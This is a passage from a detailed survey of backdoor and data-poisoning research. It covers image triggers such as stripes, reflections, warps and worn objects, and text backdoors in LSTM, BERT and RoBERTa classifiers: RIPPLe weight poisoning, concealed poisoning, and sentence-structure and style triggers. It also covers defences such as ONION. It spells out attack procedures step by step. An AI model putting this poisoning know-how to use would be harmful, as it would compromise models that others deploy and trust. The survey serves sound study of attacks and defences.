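Another test did not give the defender perfect labels. The backdoor fired only if a text contained every phrase on a secret list. The defender had to search the backdoored model for likely triggers, then label them by the model's responses. With one or two phrases on the list, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight phrases, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

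The theory doesn't depend on the type of input, so it should also apply to dirty-label backdoors in image classifiers. It doesn't cover attacks such as Sleeper Agent, which use knowledge of the trigger to optimise the poisoned inputs. It doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attacker hides the rule in the model or in the random numbers used for training.

Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger or removing the backdoor. The labels also supply the information that Khaddaj and colleagues say the data alone can't provide. To reconstruct the rule, a defender who suspects a sign classifier still has to collect enough photographs that activate the backdoor, perhaps by probing the model or investigating accidents.

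## 2019 to 2022: triggers that are hard to see or exist in the physical world

Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small patch, but a trigger can be small in several ways. It can change only a few pixels, change every pixel slightly, or make a change that people don't notice. A trigger that is small in one way may not be small in the others.

For example, in a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels with brightness from 0 to 255, adding a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to a black background changes only 16 of the 1,024 pixels, but changes each by 255 levels. Faint stripes that raise and lower the brightness by up to 20 levels change nearly all of the pixels. The overall change is usually measured by the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is about 450 for the stripes and 1,020 for the square.

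Neither measure predicts what people will notice. If a picture shifts half a pixel sideways, a pixel on the border between a dark area (50) and a bright one (200) changes to about 125, a difference of 75 levels. Few people would notice the shift because the picture still shows the same things.

### Stripes and reflections

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added faint patterns to images of the target class and left the labels correct. Their attacker knows nothing about the victim's network. On handwritten digits, the trigger is a ramp that makes the image slightly brighter from left to right. In column j of an image with m columns, it adds

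strength × j / m

The ramp is easy for a network to detect on a plain dark background but not on a detailed photograph. For traffic signs, they used six vertical stripes instead, which add

strength × sin(2π × 6 × j / m)

In the digit experiments, the researchers added a ramp of strength 30 to 30% of the images of one digit, or about 3% of the whole training set. For four target digits, the attack succeeded 49% to 73% of the time when the test images had the same ramp, and 87% to 92% of the time when the ramp had strength 80. Chen and colleagues had also succeeded by blending a cartoon faintly into the training images and more strongly into the test images. Clean accuracy in the digit experiments stayed above 97%, compared with about 99% without poison. The attack's success rate dropped rapidly when less than 20% of the target class was poisoned.

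The traffic-sign attack poisoned 20% of the images in one class, or about 200 of 16,000 images overall. Success rates for four target signs ranged from 26% to 73% with the faintest stripes in the test and from 78% to 93% with the strongest. Each rate is an average over only the seven classes easiest to attack, so the rates over all 15 other classes were lower.

In *Reflection Backdoor*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) used a trigger that resembles a reflection in a window. They dimmed a second photograph, blurred it as if it were out of focus, or doubled it as a thick pane of glass does, then added it to the image. They are a different team from the one that altered finished face networks.

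Some photographs work better than others as reflection triggers. Liu and colleagues tested 5,000 candidates, 200 at a time. In each round, they trained a network on images with these reflections added and counted how often each reflection made the network give the target label to other images. After several rounds, they kept the 200 most effective. They chose these using a dataset of German traffic signs, then used the same reflections to attack other datasets.

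The attack poisoned 20% of the target class, or between 0.6% and 3.3% of the whole training set, and kept the correct labels. Liu and colleagues reported success rates from 75% to 92%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.1 points. At the same poisoning rates, stripes succeeded between 52% and 73% of the time. Fixed patches in the style of *BadNets* reached only 11% to 43%, far below their usual rates, possibly because they were placed only on correctly labelled images in this comparison.

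The reflections were also harder to remove. Fine-tuning the last layer on clean images reduced the stripes' success rate from 73% to 25% after four passes, while the reflections still worked more than 60% of the time after 15 passes.

The test images had digital reflections from the same set of 200. The experiments therefore don't show whether someone could activate the backdoor with a real window or how often ordinary reflections would activate it by accident.

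### Slight warping

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, moved the existing pixels instead of adding anything to the image:

1. Place a grid of 4 by 4 points over the image and give each point a small random shift.
2. Interpolate between the points to obtain a smooth shift for every pixel.
3. Redraw the image, taking each pixel's colour from its shifted position.

The attacker chooses the shifts once and applies them to every triggered image. In the main experiments, each pixel moves by at most about one pixel's width.

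In Nguyen and Tran's attack, the attacker controls the whole training process, warps a tenth of the images and gives them the target label. This planted a backdoor, but the network learned small artefacts of the redrawing rather than the warp itself, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran therefore applied randomly altered versions of the warp to another fifth of the images and kept their correct labels. To fit these images, the network had to distinguish the secret warp from similar ones.

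The finished backdoor succeeded on about 99% or more of triggered images in all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 99.6%, and the model classified 94.2% of clean images correctly. It still classified 93.6% correctly when the images had a random warp instead of the secret one, so other warps didn't activate the backdoor. Neural Cleanse no longer detected the backdoor. STRIP also failed to detect it, because STRIP blends each input with other images, which destroys the warp.

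To find out what people notice, Nguyen and Tran mixed 25 genuine traffic-sign images with 25 triggered ones and asked 40 people to judge each image. They repeated this for five types of trigger and told the participants beforehand how each attack worked. The table gives the errors in per cent:

| Trigger | Triggered images judged genuine | Genuine images judged triggered | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
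| Patch | 8.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Blended image | 1.4 | 10.1 | 5.7 |
| Stripes | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Reflection | 2.3 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Warp | 38.6 | 17.4 | 28.0 |

Participants recognised stripes more reliably than patches, and missed only 2.3% of the reflections, which Liu and colleagues had designed to look natural. Warping was much harder to see, but the paper overstates this by calling it imperceptible. Participants still caught 61% of the warped images, using clues such as a round sign that was not quite round. A reviewer with no reason to look for warping would probably catch far fewer.

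Nguyen and Tran also displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The classifier was 98% accurate on the clean images, and the attack succeeded on 96% of the warped ones. The warp can therefore survive being photographed, but an attacker can't bend a real stop sign so precisely and would have to show the camera a warped picture.

### A different pattern for every image

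A defence that searches for one shared pattern has more difficulty when the trigger differs from image to image. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) review such attacks from 2020 and 2021 in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*. The input-aware attack gives each image its own patch, but the patches are visible and the attacker must control training. Another attack uses a neural network to add a faint pattern to each image, a method borrowed from steganography (hiding messages in pictures). Zhu, Li and colleagues also count WaNet as sample-specific, because the same warp changes the pixels of each image differently.

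A trigger that varies from image to image is harder to learn. Zhu and colleagues took the pixel changes that the steganographic attack had made to one image and added them to every poisoned image. They did this for three different images and repeated the test with WaNet. The fixed triggers had higher success rates than the varying ones at every poisoning rate they tried, by more than 30 percentage points at a poisoning rate of around 1%.

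The attacks were much less effective when the poisoned images had correct labels. On 100 ImageNet classes with 500 training images each, neither attack succeeded more than 2.2% of the time, even with 80% of the target class poisoned, or 0.8% of the whole set. As with the stamped birds in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, the model learned the images' ordinary features rather than the trigger. Zhu and colleagues proposed using an edited attribute, such as a particular hairstyle, as the trigger because it can change an image substantially without looking suspicious.

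### Poisoning only the labels

A company that takes its own photographs may still pay someone else to label them. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attacker is the labeller, who can't alter the images and so must use a trigger that some of them already contain.

For colour photographs, the attacker gives a random weight to each of the nine pixels in the bottom right corner and scores every training image:

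score = sum of (weight × pixel value) over the nine pixels and three colours

The attacker then gives the highest-scoring 5% of images the target label. For example, an image might score highly only if the left side of the corner is bright and the right side is dark. The rule is simple enough for a network to learn, but the relabelled images have no obvious subject in common.

Afterwards, the attacker can wait for an image that naturally scores above the threshold or slightly alter the corner of another image to raise its score. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network gave the target label to 90% of the images that naturally scored high and 48% of the altered ones. A small transformer gave it to 63% and 39%. When the attacker changed only 2% of the labels, most of the altered images did not get the target label.

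About 5% of ordinary test images should score above the threshold, and the convolutional network misclassifies 90% of those outside the target class. If the target class contains a tenth of the images, this alone would reduce clean accuracy by about 4 points, although *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes the loss as slight. Errors on ordinary images are unavoidable when the trigger occurs naturally. The paper also acknowledges that the attack might fail when the victim uses elaborate data augmentation.

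An earlier label-only attack used photographs that could have several labels at once. Its trigger was a combination of things in the scene, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The attacker had to wait for such a scene and couldn't activate the backdoor by slightly altering another photograph.

### Did less visible triggers cost more?

The table compares these attacks with the bright pixels and sunglasses of 2017.

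| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Attacker's control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright pixel on digits | About 10% or more | All of training | Over 99% |
| Digital purple sunglasses | 0.01% to 0.05% (57 images) | Added images and their labels | Over 90% |
| Ramp on digits | 3% | Images of the target class | 49% to 73%, or 87% to 92% with a stronger ramp in use |
| Stripes on traffic signs | About 1.3% | Images of the target class | 78% to 93% with the strongest stripes, on the seven easiest classes |
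| Reflections | 0.6% to 3.3% | Images of the target class | 75% to 92% |
| Warp | 10%, plus 20% with altered warps and correct labels | All of training | About 99% or more |
| Natural feature, labels only | 5% | Labels | 39% to 77% on altered images |

The sunglasses trigger needed far less poison than any of the newer triggers, but several of the newer attacks also used correct labels, which make any trigger harder to learn. The warp attack used as much poison and gave the attacker as much control as the bright-pixel attack, and Nguyen and Tran had no reason to look for the smallest amount of poison that would work. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to faint triggers and how much is due to the other restrictions.

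Truong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing four triggers with wrong labels and the same poisoning rate, 10% of the target class. The triggers were a black square in a fixed position, the same square in random positions, faint stripes, and a faint pattern built from directions in which the training images vary little. On photographs of flowers, the fixed square succeeded 33% to 75% of the time across three architectures, and the stripes 14% to 24%. On CIFAR-10, the fixed square succeeded 67% to 74% of the time, and the stripes 63% to 90%.

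The stripes also needed the least poison on CIFAR-10. They were very effective on one network when only 2% of the target class, or 0.2% of the training set, was poisoned. The stripes and the low-variance pattern generally worked less well when Truong and colleagues made them more transparent, but the more visible of two different triggers isn't always easier to learn.

### Objects worn on the face

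All of these triggers require someone to edit an image. An intruder standing in front of a camera needs a physical object, like the Post-it note and real glasses used in small tests in 2017. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, with 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. In 2,670 of them, the volunteer wore one of seven objects.

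The attacker adds photographs with wrong labels but doesn't control training. The victim starts with a network that already recognises faces, replaces its last layer and trains only the last two layers. Wenger and colleagues tried each volunteer in turn as the target and averaged the results. With 25% of the training set poisoned, the success rates on three networks, in per cent, were:

| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet | Lowest clean accuracy |
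|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100 | 98 | 96 | 90 |
| Sunglasses | 100 | 100 | 94 | 99 |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99 | 99 | 95 | 90 |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99 | 99 | 95 | 90 |
| White tape | 98 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Bandana | 98 | 99 | 98 | 94 |
| Clip-on earrings | 69 | 58 | 85 | 63 |

Models trained without poisoned data had a clean accuracy of at least 99%. Sunglasses triggers had a negligible effect on it, but stickers and tattoos lowered it by up to 10 percentage points, even though Wenger and colleagues call the effect of the successful triggers negligible.

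The attacker needed to add only about 140 photographs to reach the 25% rate, because the training set had only about 430 clean ones. However, each volunteer had only about 43 clean training photographs, so poison made up more than three-quarters of the images under the target's name, and anyone who looked through them would see mostly other people.

In tests by Wenger and colleagues, Neural Cleanse detected 60% of the models with the sticker backdoor but none of those with a tattoo or bandana. Spectral signatures and activation clustering each found roughly half of the poisoned photographs or fewer. The researchers conclude that real objects break the assumptions of these defences. But spectral signatures and activation clustering were designed to find a minority of poisoned images under a label, and here the poisoned images were the majority, so the test doesn't show how well these two methods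 would work against a smaller number of photographs with real objects.

Two more experiments gave the attacker less control. In the first, Wenger and colleagues added their ten volunteers to a dataset of 65 public figures, poisoned a quarter of the volunteers' photographs, and used a public figure as the target. Sunglasses still activated the backdoor every time, but the success rate for white tape fell to 68%. In the second, they pasted sunglasses and bandanas onto the training photographs digitally, and real ones activated the backdoor about as well as digital ones. Chen and colleagues had found that digitally edited training photographs alone were not enough to make their real glasses work, so an attacker can't rely on digital edits for every object and network.

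Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, tried to identify the object that activates such a backdoor. Guards could watch for the method's five best guesses, which included a compromised network's true trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

### When the trigger moves or changes

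The earrings were a poor trigger because of where people wear them. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved them onto the face and trained new networks, the attack's success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. When they moved other triggers off the face, the rate fell from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for bandanas. A network that already recognises faces relies mainly on the middle of the face, and the victim retrained too little of the network to change this. A network trained from scratch might learn to use earrings more easily.

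These tests kept the trigger in the same place during training and use. An attacker may be unable to do that in the real world, where a sticker can be placed slightly too high or a camera can view it from another angle. Zhu and colleagues note that backdoors may become less effective when the trigger differs from the one in the training set. Some defences exploit this by altering each image before it reaches the model, which can disrupt the trigger without changing the model.

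A backdoor can still work well when the trigger used at test time differs from the one used in training. Barni and colleagues' ramps worked better at test time when they were stronger than the faint ones in the training set. But a stronger ramp has the same shape and position as the original, while a shifted patch changes different pixels.

An attacker can prepare for a trigger that moves by varying its position during training. Truong and colleagues did this with a randomly placed square, but it needed more poisoned data than any of their other triggers and reached only moderate success even at impractically high poisoning rates. Wenger and colleagues had an easier task, because people always wear sunglasses in roughly the same place. They also flipped, shifted and rotated the photographs during training, so the networks trained on each object at many angles.

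## 2019 to 2023: backdoors in text and sentiment classifiers

An attacker can gradually fade an image trigger, as Chen and colleagues did with their cartoon, but a word is either in a review or not. An out-of-place word may break the grammar or attract a reader's attention, and replacing one word with another may change the meaning so much that the label no longer fits. Text is easier to attack in one respect, because a typed sentence reaches the classifier exactly as the attacker wrote it, whereas a camera may capture a sticker from the wrong angle.

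A neural text classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. Recurrent networks read the embeddings one at a time and carry a memory from word to word. In the LSTM (long short-term memory), a widely used version, the update is roughly

new memory = a × old memory + b × content of the current word

The network recalculates a and b, which lie between 0 and 1, at each word, so it can learn to store a particular word and keep it until the end of the text. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, is a newer type of network that processes all the words together. Its developers pretrained it on a very large collection of unlabelled text. A user then fine-tunes it on labelled examples of one task.

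### A sentence hidden in film reviews

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, trained an LSTM on 10,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and tested it on another 10,000. The attacker knows nothing about the model and can only tamper with some of the training data. The attacker takes negative reviews, inserts a fixed sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" at a random point in each, and labels them positive. The inserted sentence often interrupts another, but the random placement teaches the network to respond to the trigger anywhere in a text, so the attacker can later place it where it reads naturally.

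The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, for triggers of three lengths:

| Poisoned reviews | 5 words | 10 words | 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.5 | 72.6 | 78.4 |
| 100 (1%) | 82.0 | 90.3 | 95.5 |
| 200 (2%) | 96.8 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| 500 (5%) | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.4 |

Clean accuracy was 84.5% without poison and between 83.5% and 84.4% with it. The abstract gives a success rate of around 95% with 1% poison, but only the longest trigger reached it. Longer triggers raised the success rate most when few reviews were poisoned, and length hardly mattered with 300 or more poisoned reviews.

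Dai and Chen did not test sentences similar to the trigger, although Chen and colleagues had tested other pairs of glasses. The network may have learned the whole sentence or only part of it, such as "3D". If it learned only part, reviewers of 3D films would sometimes activate the backdoor by accident.

### Poisoning a model before its user fine-tunes it

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied an attacker who publishes a poisoned version of a pretrained model and adds nothing to the user's data. The results therefore aren't comparable with a count of poisoned reviews. The user's fine-tuning may overwrite the backdoor. A weakened backdoor had survived retraining in the traffic-sign network of Gu and colleagues, but there the user retrained only the final layers, while here the user fine-tunes every weight.

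Write L_P for the poisoning loss, which is low when the model gives triggered texts the target label, and L_FT for the loss that the user minimises in fine-tuning. One step of fine-tuning with learning rate η changes the poisoning loss by about

−η × (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the step weakens the backdoor. With gradients of (2, 1) and (−1, 1), for example, the dot product is −1, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the poisoning loss by about 0.1. Kurita and colleagues therefore minimise

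L_P + λ × max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The second term penalises conflict between the backdoor and the user's task, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The method is called RIPPLe. An attacker without the user's data can calculate ∇L_FT on a public dataset for a similar task.

The triggers were five rare strings: "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". Such strings almost never appear in the user's data, so fine-tuning barely changes their embeddings. The attacker can take advantage of this before running RIPPLe:

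1. Train a simple classifier on word counts and pick the ten words that best indicate the target label, favouring common words.
2. Fine-tune a clean model on the task and average those ten words' embeddings.
3. Give each trigger this average as its new embedding.

Kurita and colleagues gave the string "cf" a starting embedding similar to those of words like "great" and "amazing". They called this step embedding surgery and the full method RIPPLES.

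They tested it on BERT in three tasks, trying to make the model label negative reviews as positive, toxic posts as harmless and spam as legitimate mail. They inserted one trigger into each review sentence, three into each post and 30 into each e-mail, because these averaged about 11, 32 and 328 words. "Simple poisoning" in the table means training on triggered texts without RIPPLe or embedding surgery. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the score on clean texts.

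| Task | Attacker's data | Simple poisoning | RIPPLES | Clean score without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | The user's | 100, 91.5 | 100, 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Sentiment | IMDb reviews | 14.5, 83.1 | 100, 92.2 | 92.9 |
| Toxicity | The user's | 99.2, 78.3 | 100, 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Toxicity | Jigsaw comments | 74.2, 81.2 | 96.7, 80.7 | 80.2 |
| Spam | The user's | 97.1, 41.0 | 57.8, 98.8 | 99.0 |
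| Spam | Lingspam e-mails | 97.3, 41.0 | 60.5, 68.8 | 99.0 |

The clean score is accuracy for sentiment. For the other tasks it is the average F1 score over the two classes, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of texts assigned a label that belong to that class, and recall is the share of texts in that class that are assigned the label.

For sentiment classifiers, RIPPLES improved on simple poisoning mainly when the attacker had only IMDb reviews. With Yelp or Amazon reviews, simple poisoning also succeeded every time, though it lowered clean accuracy by up to 2 points. For spam filters, simple poisoning worked only by ruining the filter, leaving it with a clean score of 41, too low for anyone to deploy. When the attacker had the user's data, RIPPLES kept the filter intact, but the filter still caught more than 40% of the triggered spam. Kurita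 and colleagues suggest that spam is hard to disguise because it repeats obvious signals, such as get-rich-quick schemes.

Users can unknowingly weaken the attack through their choice of fine-tuning settings. Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cut the batch size from 32 to 8. The success rate of RIPPLES on sentiment fell from 100% to between 50% and 63%, while an unpoisoned model lost 2 points of accuracy. The toxicity backdoor still worked 82% to 100% of the time.

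Triggers can also be meaningful words. In another test, the triggers were the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia. They made the classifier label every negative sentence as positive, while its accuracy on sentences without triggers was 92%. A company could use such a backdoor to improve its ratings.

As a defence, Kurita and colleagues measured how often each word in the vocabulary changed the model's answers when they inserted it into sample texts. In the sentiment and toxicity models, the triggers stood out as rare words with very large effects. They were harder to detect in the spam filter, where the attack was weaker. This method tests one word at a time, so it would miss a trigger that needs several words together.

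### Poison that never mentions its trigger

If a developer notices that every review containing "cf" is classified as positive, they can search the training data for "cf" and delete the matching examples. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, made poisoned sentences that such a search can't find, because none of them contains the trigger. Their triggers were phrases that people write anyway, such as the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die", so ordinary reviewers activate the backdoor without meaning to and the attacker doesn't have to modify the test inputs.

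The attacker has to solve the two-level problem from the work on support vector machines, since the effect of a poisoned sentence depends on how the victim trains. Like the makers of *MetaPoison*, Wallace and colleagues approximate the training by looking a short way ahead, in their case one step:

θ′ = θ − η × (gradient of the training loss on clean and poisoned sentences)

They then measure the attacker's loss at θ′. This is the model's loss on 50 handwritten negative sentences that contain the trigger phrase, when the attacker wants the answer "positive". Its gradient with respect to the poisoned sentence shows which changes would help. With an image, the attacker would move the pixels along this gradient. Words can't move gradually, so the attack replaces them instead:

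1. Start with a negative sentence that contains the phrase, and label it positive.
2. Choose a position in the sentence. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary, take the dot product of its embedding with the gradient there.
3. Keep the 50 tokens with the lowest values, which should reduce the attacker's loss most.
4. Try all 50 and keep the one that gives the lowest loss.
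5. Continue until no token of the trigger phrase remains.

Step 4 is necessary because the gradient is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large change. The attacker doesn't know the victim's parameters, so the attack averages the gradient over several unpoisoned models that started from different random values and stopped at different points in training. The attack still assumes that the attacker can guess the architecture.

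One sentence originally said that the Bond film "is a big fat waste of time". The search replaced the film's title, producing "a regret in injustice is a big fat waste of time", and kept the label "positive".

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and tested it on 100 negative sentences about the film. The model labelled 49% of the test sentences positive when the training data contained 50 concealed sentences, and all of them positive when it contained 50 sentences that named the film openly. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 points, from 94.8% to 94.7%. The concealed attack also worked, to varying degrees, on the other two phrases, "Empirical Methods in NLP" and "this talentless actor".

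The training set had 67,439 examples, so the poisoning rate was 0.07%. Most of these examples are labelled fragments of longer sentences, and only 6,920 are complete sentences. Relative to the number of complete sentences, the poisoning rate was 0.7%.

The concealment also hides the poisoned sentences only from a search for the trigger phrase. The sentences are often ungrammatical, and many still read as complaints despite their positive labels, so someone who read the file and checked the labels would have a good chance of noticing them.

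Wallace and colleagues tried three defences. One was to stop training early, because accuracy on ordinary sentences rises faster than the attack's success rate. This costs some accuracy, and a defender who doesn't know about the attack can't tell when to stop. The second used a language model, which predicts each word of a text from the words before it, to look for odd sentences. The usual measure of oddness is perplexity:

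perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the language model gave to each word that came next. If every word has a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. The defender reads the sentences with the highest perplexity first. After 622 sentences, about 9% of the total, the defender would have found 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. By reading the same number at random, the defender would have found four or five. The ranking didn't find more because many genuine film reviews are also written in strange English.

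The third defence ranks training sentences by how close their features are to those of misclassified sentences about the film. The first 1,555 sentences in the ranking, 22% of the training set, included 42 of the 50 poisoned ones. But the defender has to know the trigger phrase already.

The method also worked on models that produce text, though less well. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of a language model's continuations of "Apple iPhone" were negative. With up to 150 examples, a German-to-English translation model turned "iced coffee" into "hot coffee" more than 40% of the time, although Wallace and colleagues let the poisoned examples contain the word "coffee" in that test.

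### Sentence structure and style as triggers

Another way to avoid odd words is to rewrite the whole sentence. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a sentence structure as the trigger, with a subordinate clause followed by a comma and the main clause. A paraphrasing program turned a remark that there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer into "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The victim's model has to learn to label sentences with this structure "positive", whatever their words.

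The attacker counts how often each of 20 candidate sentence structures occurs in the training data and picks the rarest. In the film-review data, the rarest made up 0.01% of sentences. When Qi and colleagues instead used a plain subject and verb, which made up 32%, the attack's success rate on BERT fell from 96.9% to 88.9% and clean accuracy fell from 90.4% to 86.6%. As with the bright pixel on handwritten digits, the trigger works best when it is rare in clean data.

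In the main tests, the attack succeeded on 98% to nearly 100% of triggered texts when the victim used BERT, and on 93% to 98% with an LSTM. BERT's clean accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.2% to 90.9%. After the victim fine-tuned BERT again on clean data, the attack still had a success rate of 91.5% on film reviews and over 99% on two other tasks. In a separate test, BERT's features distinguished rewritten sentences from originals 97% of the time, compared with 78% for the LSTM's. Qi and colleagues suggest that more powerful models may be more vulnerable because they learn such abstract features more easily.

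The attack poisoned a large share of the training data: 20%, or about 1,400 of the 6,920 film-review sentences, and 30% when the victim would fine-tune the model again. Qi and colleagues chose the rates that gave the highest attack success while reducing clean accuracy by less than 2 points in validation, so lower rates might also have worked.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used literary style as the trigger instead. A program rewrote sentences in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, poetry, song lyrics or tweets. The attacker picks the style that the victim's type of model recognises most easily. The Bible style was the easiest to recognise and succeeded on 94.7% of film-review sentences, compared with 72.3% for the tweet style. Across three tasks and three models, the success rate ranged from 90% to 98%, slightly below the rates for inserted words. Accuracy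 on clean film reviews fell by 2 to 3 points.

This attacker controls the training and adds a second loss, which trains the model to predict whether each text is poisoned, to make it more sensitive to style. The extra loss made little difference. Without it, the attack using the Bible style still succeeded 92.2% of the time on BERT, so an attacker who can only add data might do nearly as well. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) presents a similar attack in which the attacker chooses the style.

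### Do the rewritten sentences look natural?

Both teams showed people 200 film-review sentences, 40 of which contained a trigger, and asked them which a person had written and which a machine had altered. Three people judged each sentence and the majority decided. In the *Hidden Killer* test, the F1 score for finding triggered sentences was 72.5 for rare words, 86.8 for a fixed inserted sentence and only 9.9 for the new sentence structure. Going by the published scores, people found 29 of the 40 sentences with rare words, but only about two of the 40 restructured ones.

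People trying to spot the Bible-style sentences had an F1 score of 15.1. The scores imply that they found four of the 40 and wrongly flagged nine genuine sentences. They found 35 of the 40 sentences with inserted rare words.

These tests probably understate how easily the triggers would be noticed in practice, because people judged each sentence separately and without seeing its label. In the poisoned training set, a structure that was almost absent before poisoning accounts for a fifth of the sentences, and many of them have the wrong label. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023) reports that the structure stands out. It instead uses language models to paraphrase the poisoned texts, without specifying any trigger.

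Rewriting can also change the meaning. In one published example, the Bible style turned praise for "a stunning lyrical work" into praise for a mighty work of the lord. Qi, Chen and colleagues also ran the same rewriting program on sentences given to models without backdoors, trying up to 50 versions of each sentence. They changed BERT's answer on 91% of film-review sentences, but people judged that only about half of a sample of successful rewrites kept the original sentiment. The backdoor tests don't search for a rewrite that changes the model's answer, so the effect of rewriting alone must be smaller there. But neither paper reports how often a clean model gives the target label to the same triggered sentences, so some of the reported success rate of 90% or more may not be due to the backdoor.

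### Deleting the words that don't fit

The best-known text defence of this period, ONION, checks each text as it arrives and needs neither the training data nor the model's parameters. It calculates, for each word,

suspicion = perplexity of the text − perplexity of the text without the word

and deletes words whose removal makes the text much less surprising. A stray "cf" in a film review scores highly, because no language model expects it.

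Qi, Li and colleagues compared ONION with two defences that rewrite the whole text. One translates it into Chinese and back. The other uses the attacker's own paraphrasing program to give every sentence a common structure. The table shows attack success rates on BERT for film reviews, in per cent:

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | Translation and back | Common structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100 | 40.3 | 49.9 | 58.3 |
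| Fixed sentence | 100 | 81.3 | 53.8 | 66.4 |
| Sentence structure | 98.2 | 98.0 | 91.6 | 62.0 |
| *Accuracy of a clean model* | *92.2* | *91.3* | *85.1* | *82.0* |

ONION more than halved the success rate of the rare-word trigger and lowered accuracy by about one point. It had no effect on the sentence-structure trigger, because that trigger leaves no single word out of place. It had just as little effect on the Bible-style trigger, which still succeeded 94.6% of the time.

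The result for the fixed sentence is less certain. Qi, Chen and colleagues tested ONION on the same dataset and type of model with an almost identical trigger sentence, and the success rate fell to 30.9% instead of 81.3%. ONION also reduced clean accuracy more in their test, by about 3 points on that model compared with less than 2, so it may have deleted more words.

Only rewriting sentences into a common structure substantially weakened the syntactic trigger, and it lowered the clean model's accuracy by 10 points. Qi and colleagues call both rewriting defences impractical for this reason. The defender would also have to guess that the trigger is a sentence structure. Some of the remaining 62% attack success rate is probably ordinary error, since rewriting damages sentences with or without a trigger.

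A company that trains its own model can look for poison earlier. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) looks for the words behind a backdoor by examining how the LSTM's internal state changes as it reads each training text. The method then removes the texts that contain those words, and it doesn't need a trusted dataset. Because it looks for keywords, it has the same weakness as ONION when the trigger is a structure or a style.

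Later defences targeted these triggers. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) replaces the meaningful words in a sentence but keeps its structure. If the label stays the same although the meaning has changed, the structure is probably responsible. This resembles STRIP's blending test for images. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) applies pruning to models with syntactic and style backdoors, as Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had done with image networks. The attacks of 2019 to 2021 are still the standard tests. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests its method for removing backdoors from trained models against a rare word, a fixed phrase and the *Hidden Killer* structure, with triggers in 10% of the samples outside the target class.

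### Poisoned text with correct labels

Most of these attacks leave wrong labels in the training data. Backdoors are harder to plant in text when the labels are correct, as with the stamped birds in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. The model can already predict a positive review's label from the praise in it, so it is less likely to learn a trigger.

*Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) avoids the problem by using no trigger. It constructs correctly labelled training sentences that make the model misclassify a particular test sentence. Despite its title, the attack is closer to the single-input attack with poisoned frogs than to a backdoor, and its very high success rates on three datasets don't measure the same thing as those of *Hidden Killer*. ONION had almost no effect on it, as expected with no trigger word to delete.

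BITE, another clean-label attack, does use triggers. It picks words that are already somewhat associated with the target label and works them into texts of that class through natural-looking insertions and substitutions. Each round of edits strengthens the association. Spreading the trigger over many ordinary words makes each of them less conspicuous than "cf". To change the label of a later text, the attacker must fit enough of these words into it.

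Attackers have also used synonyms as triggers, with a program that learns which words to swap. In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, translating texts into another language and back reduced the synonym attack's success rate by 25 points, probably because the translator chose different synonyms. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes a general trade-off between effectiveness and stealth in text attacks, and judges triggers based on structure or style to be less effective than single words.

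### From sentiment classifiers to instruction-tuned models

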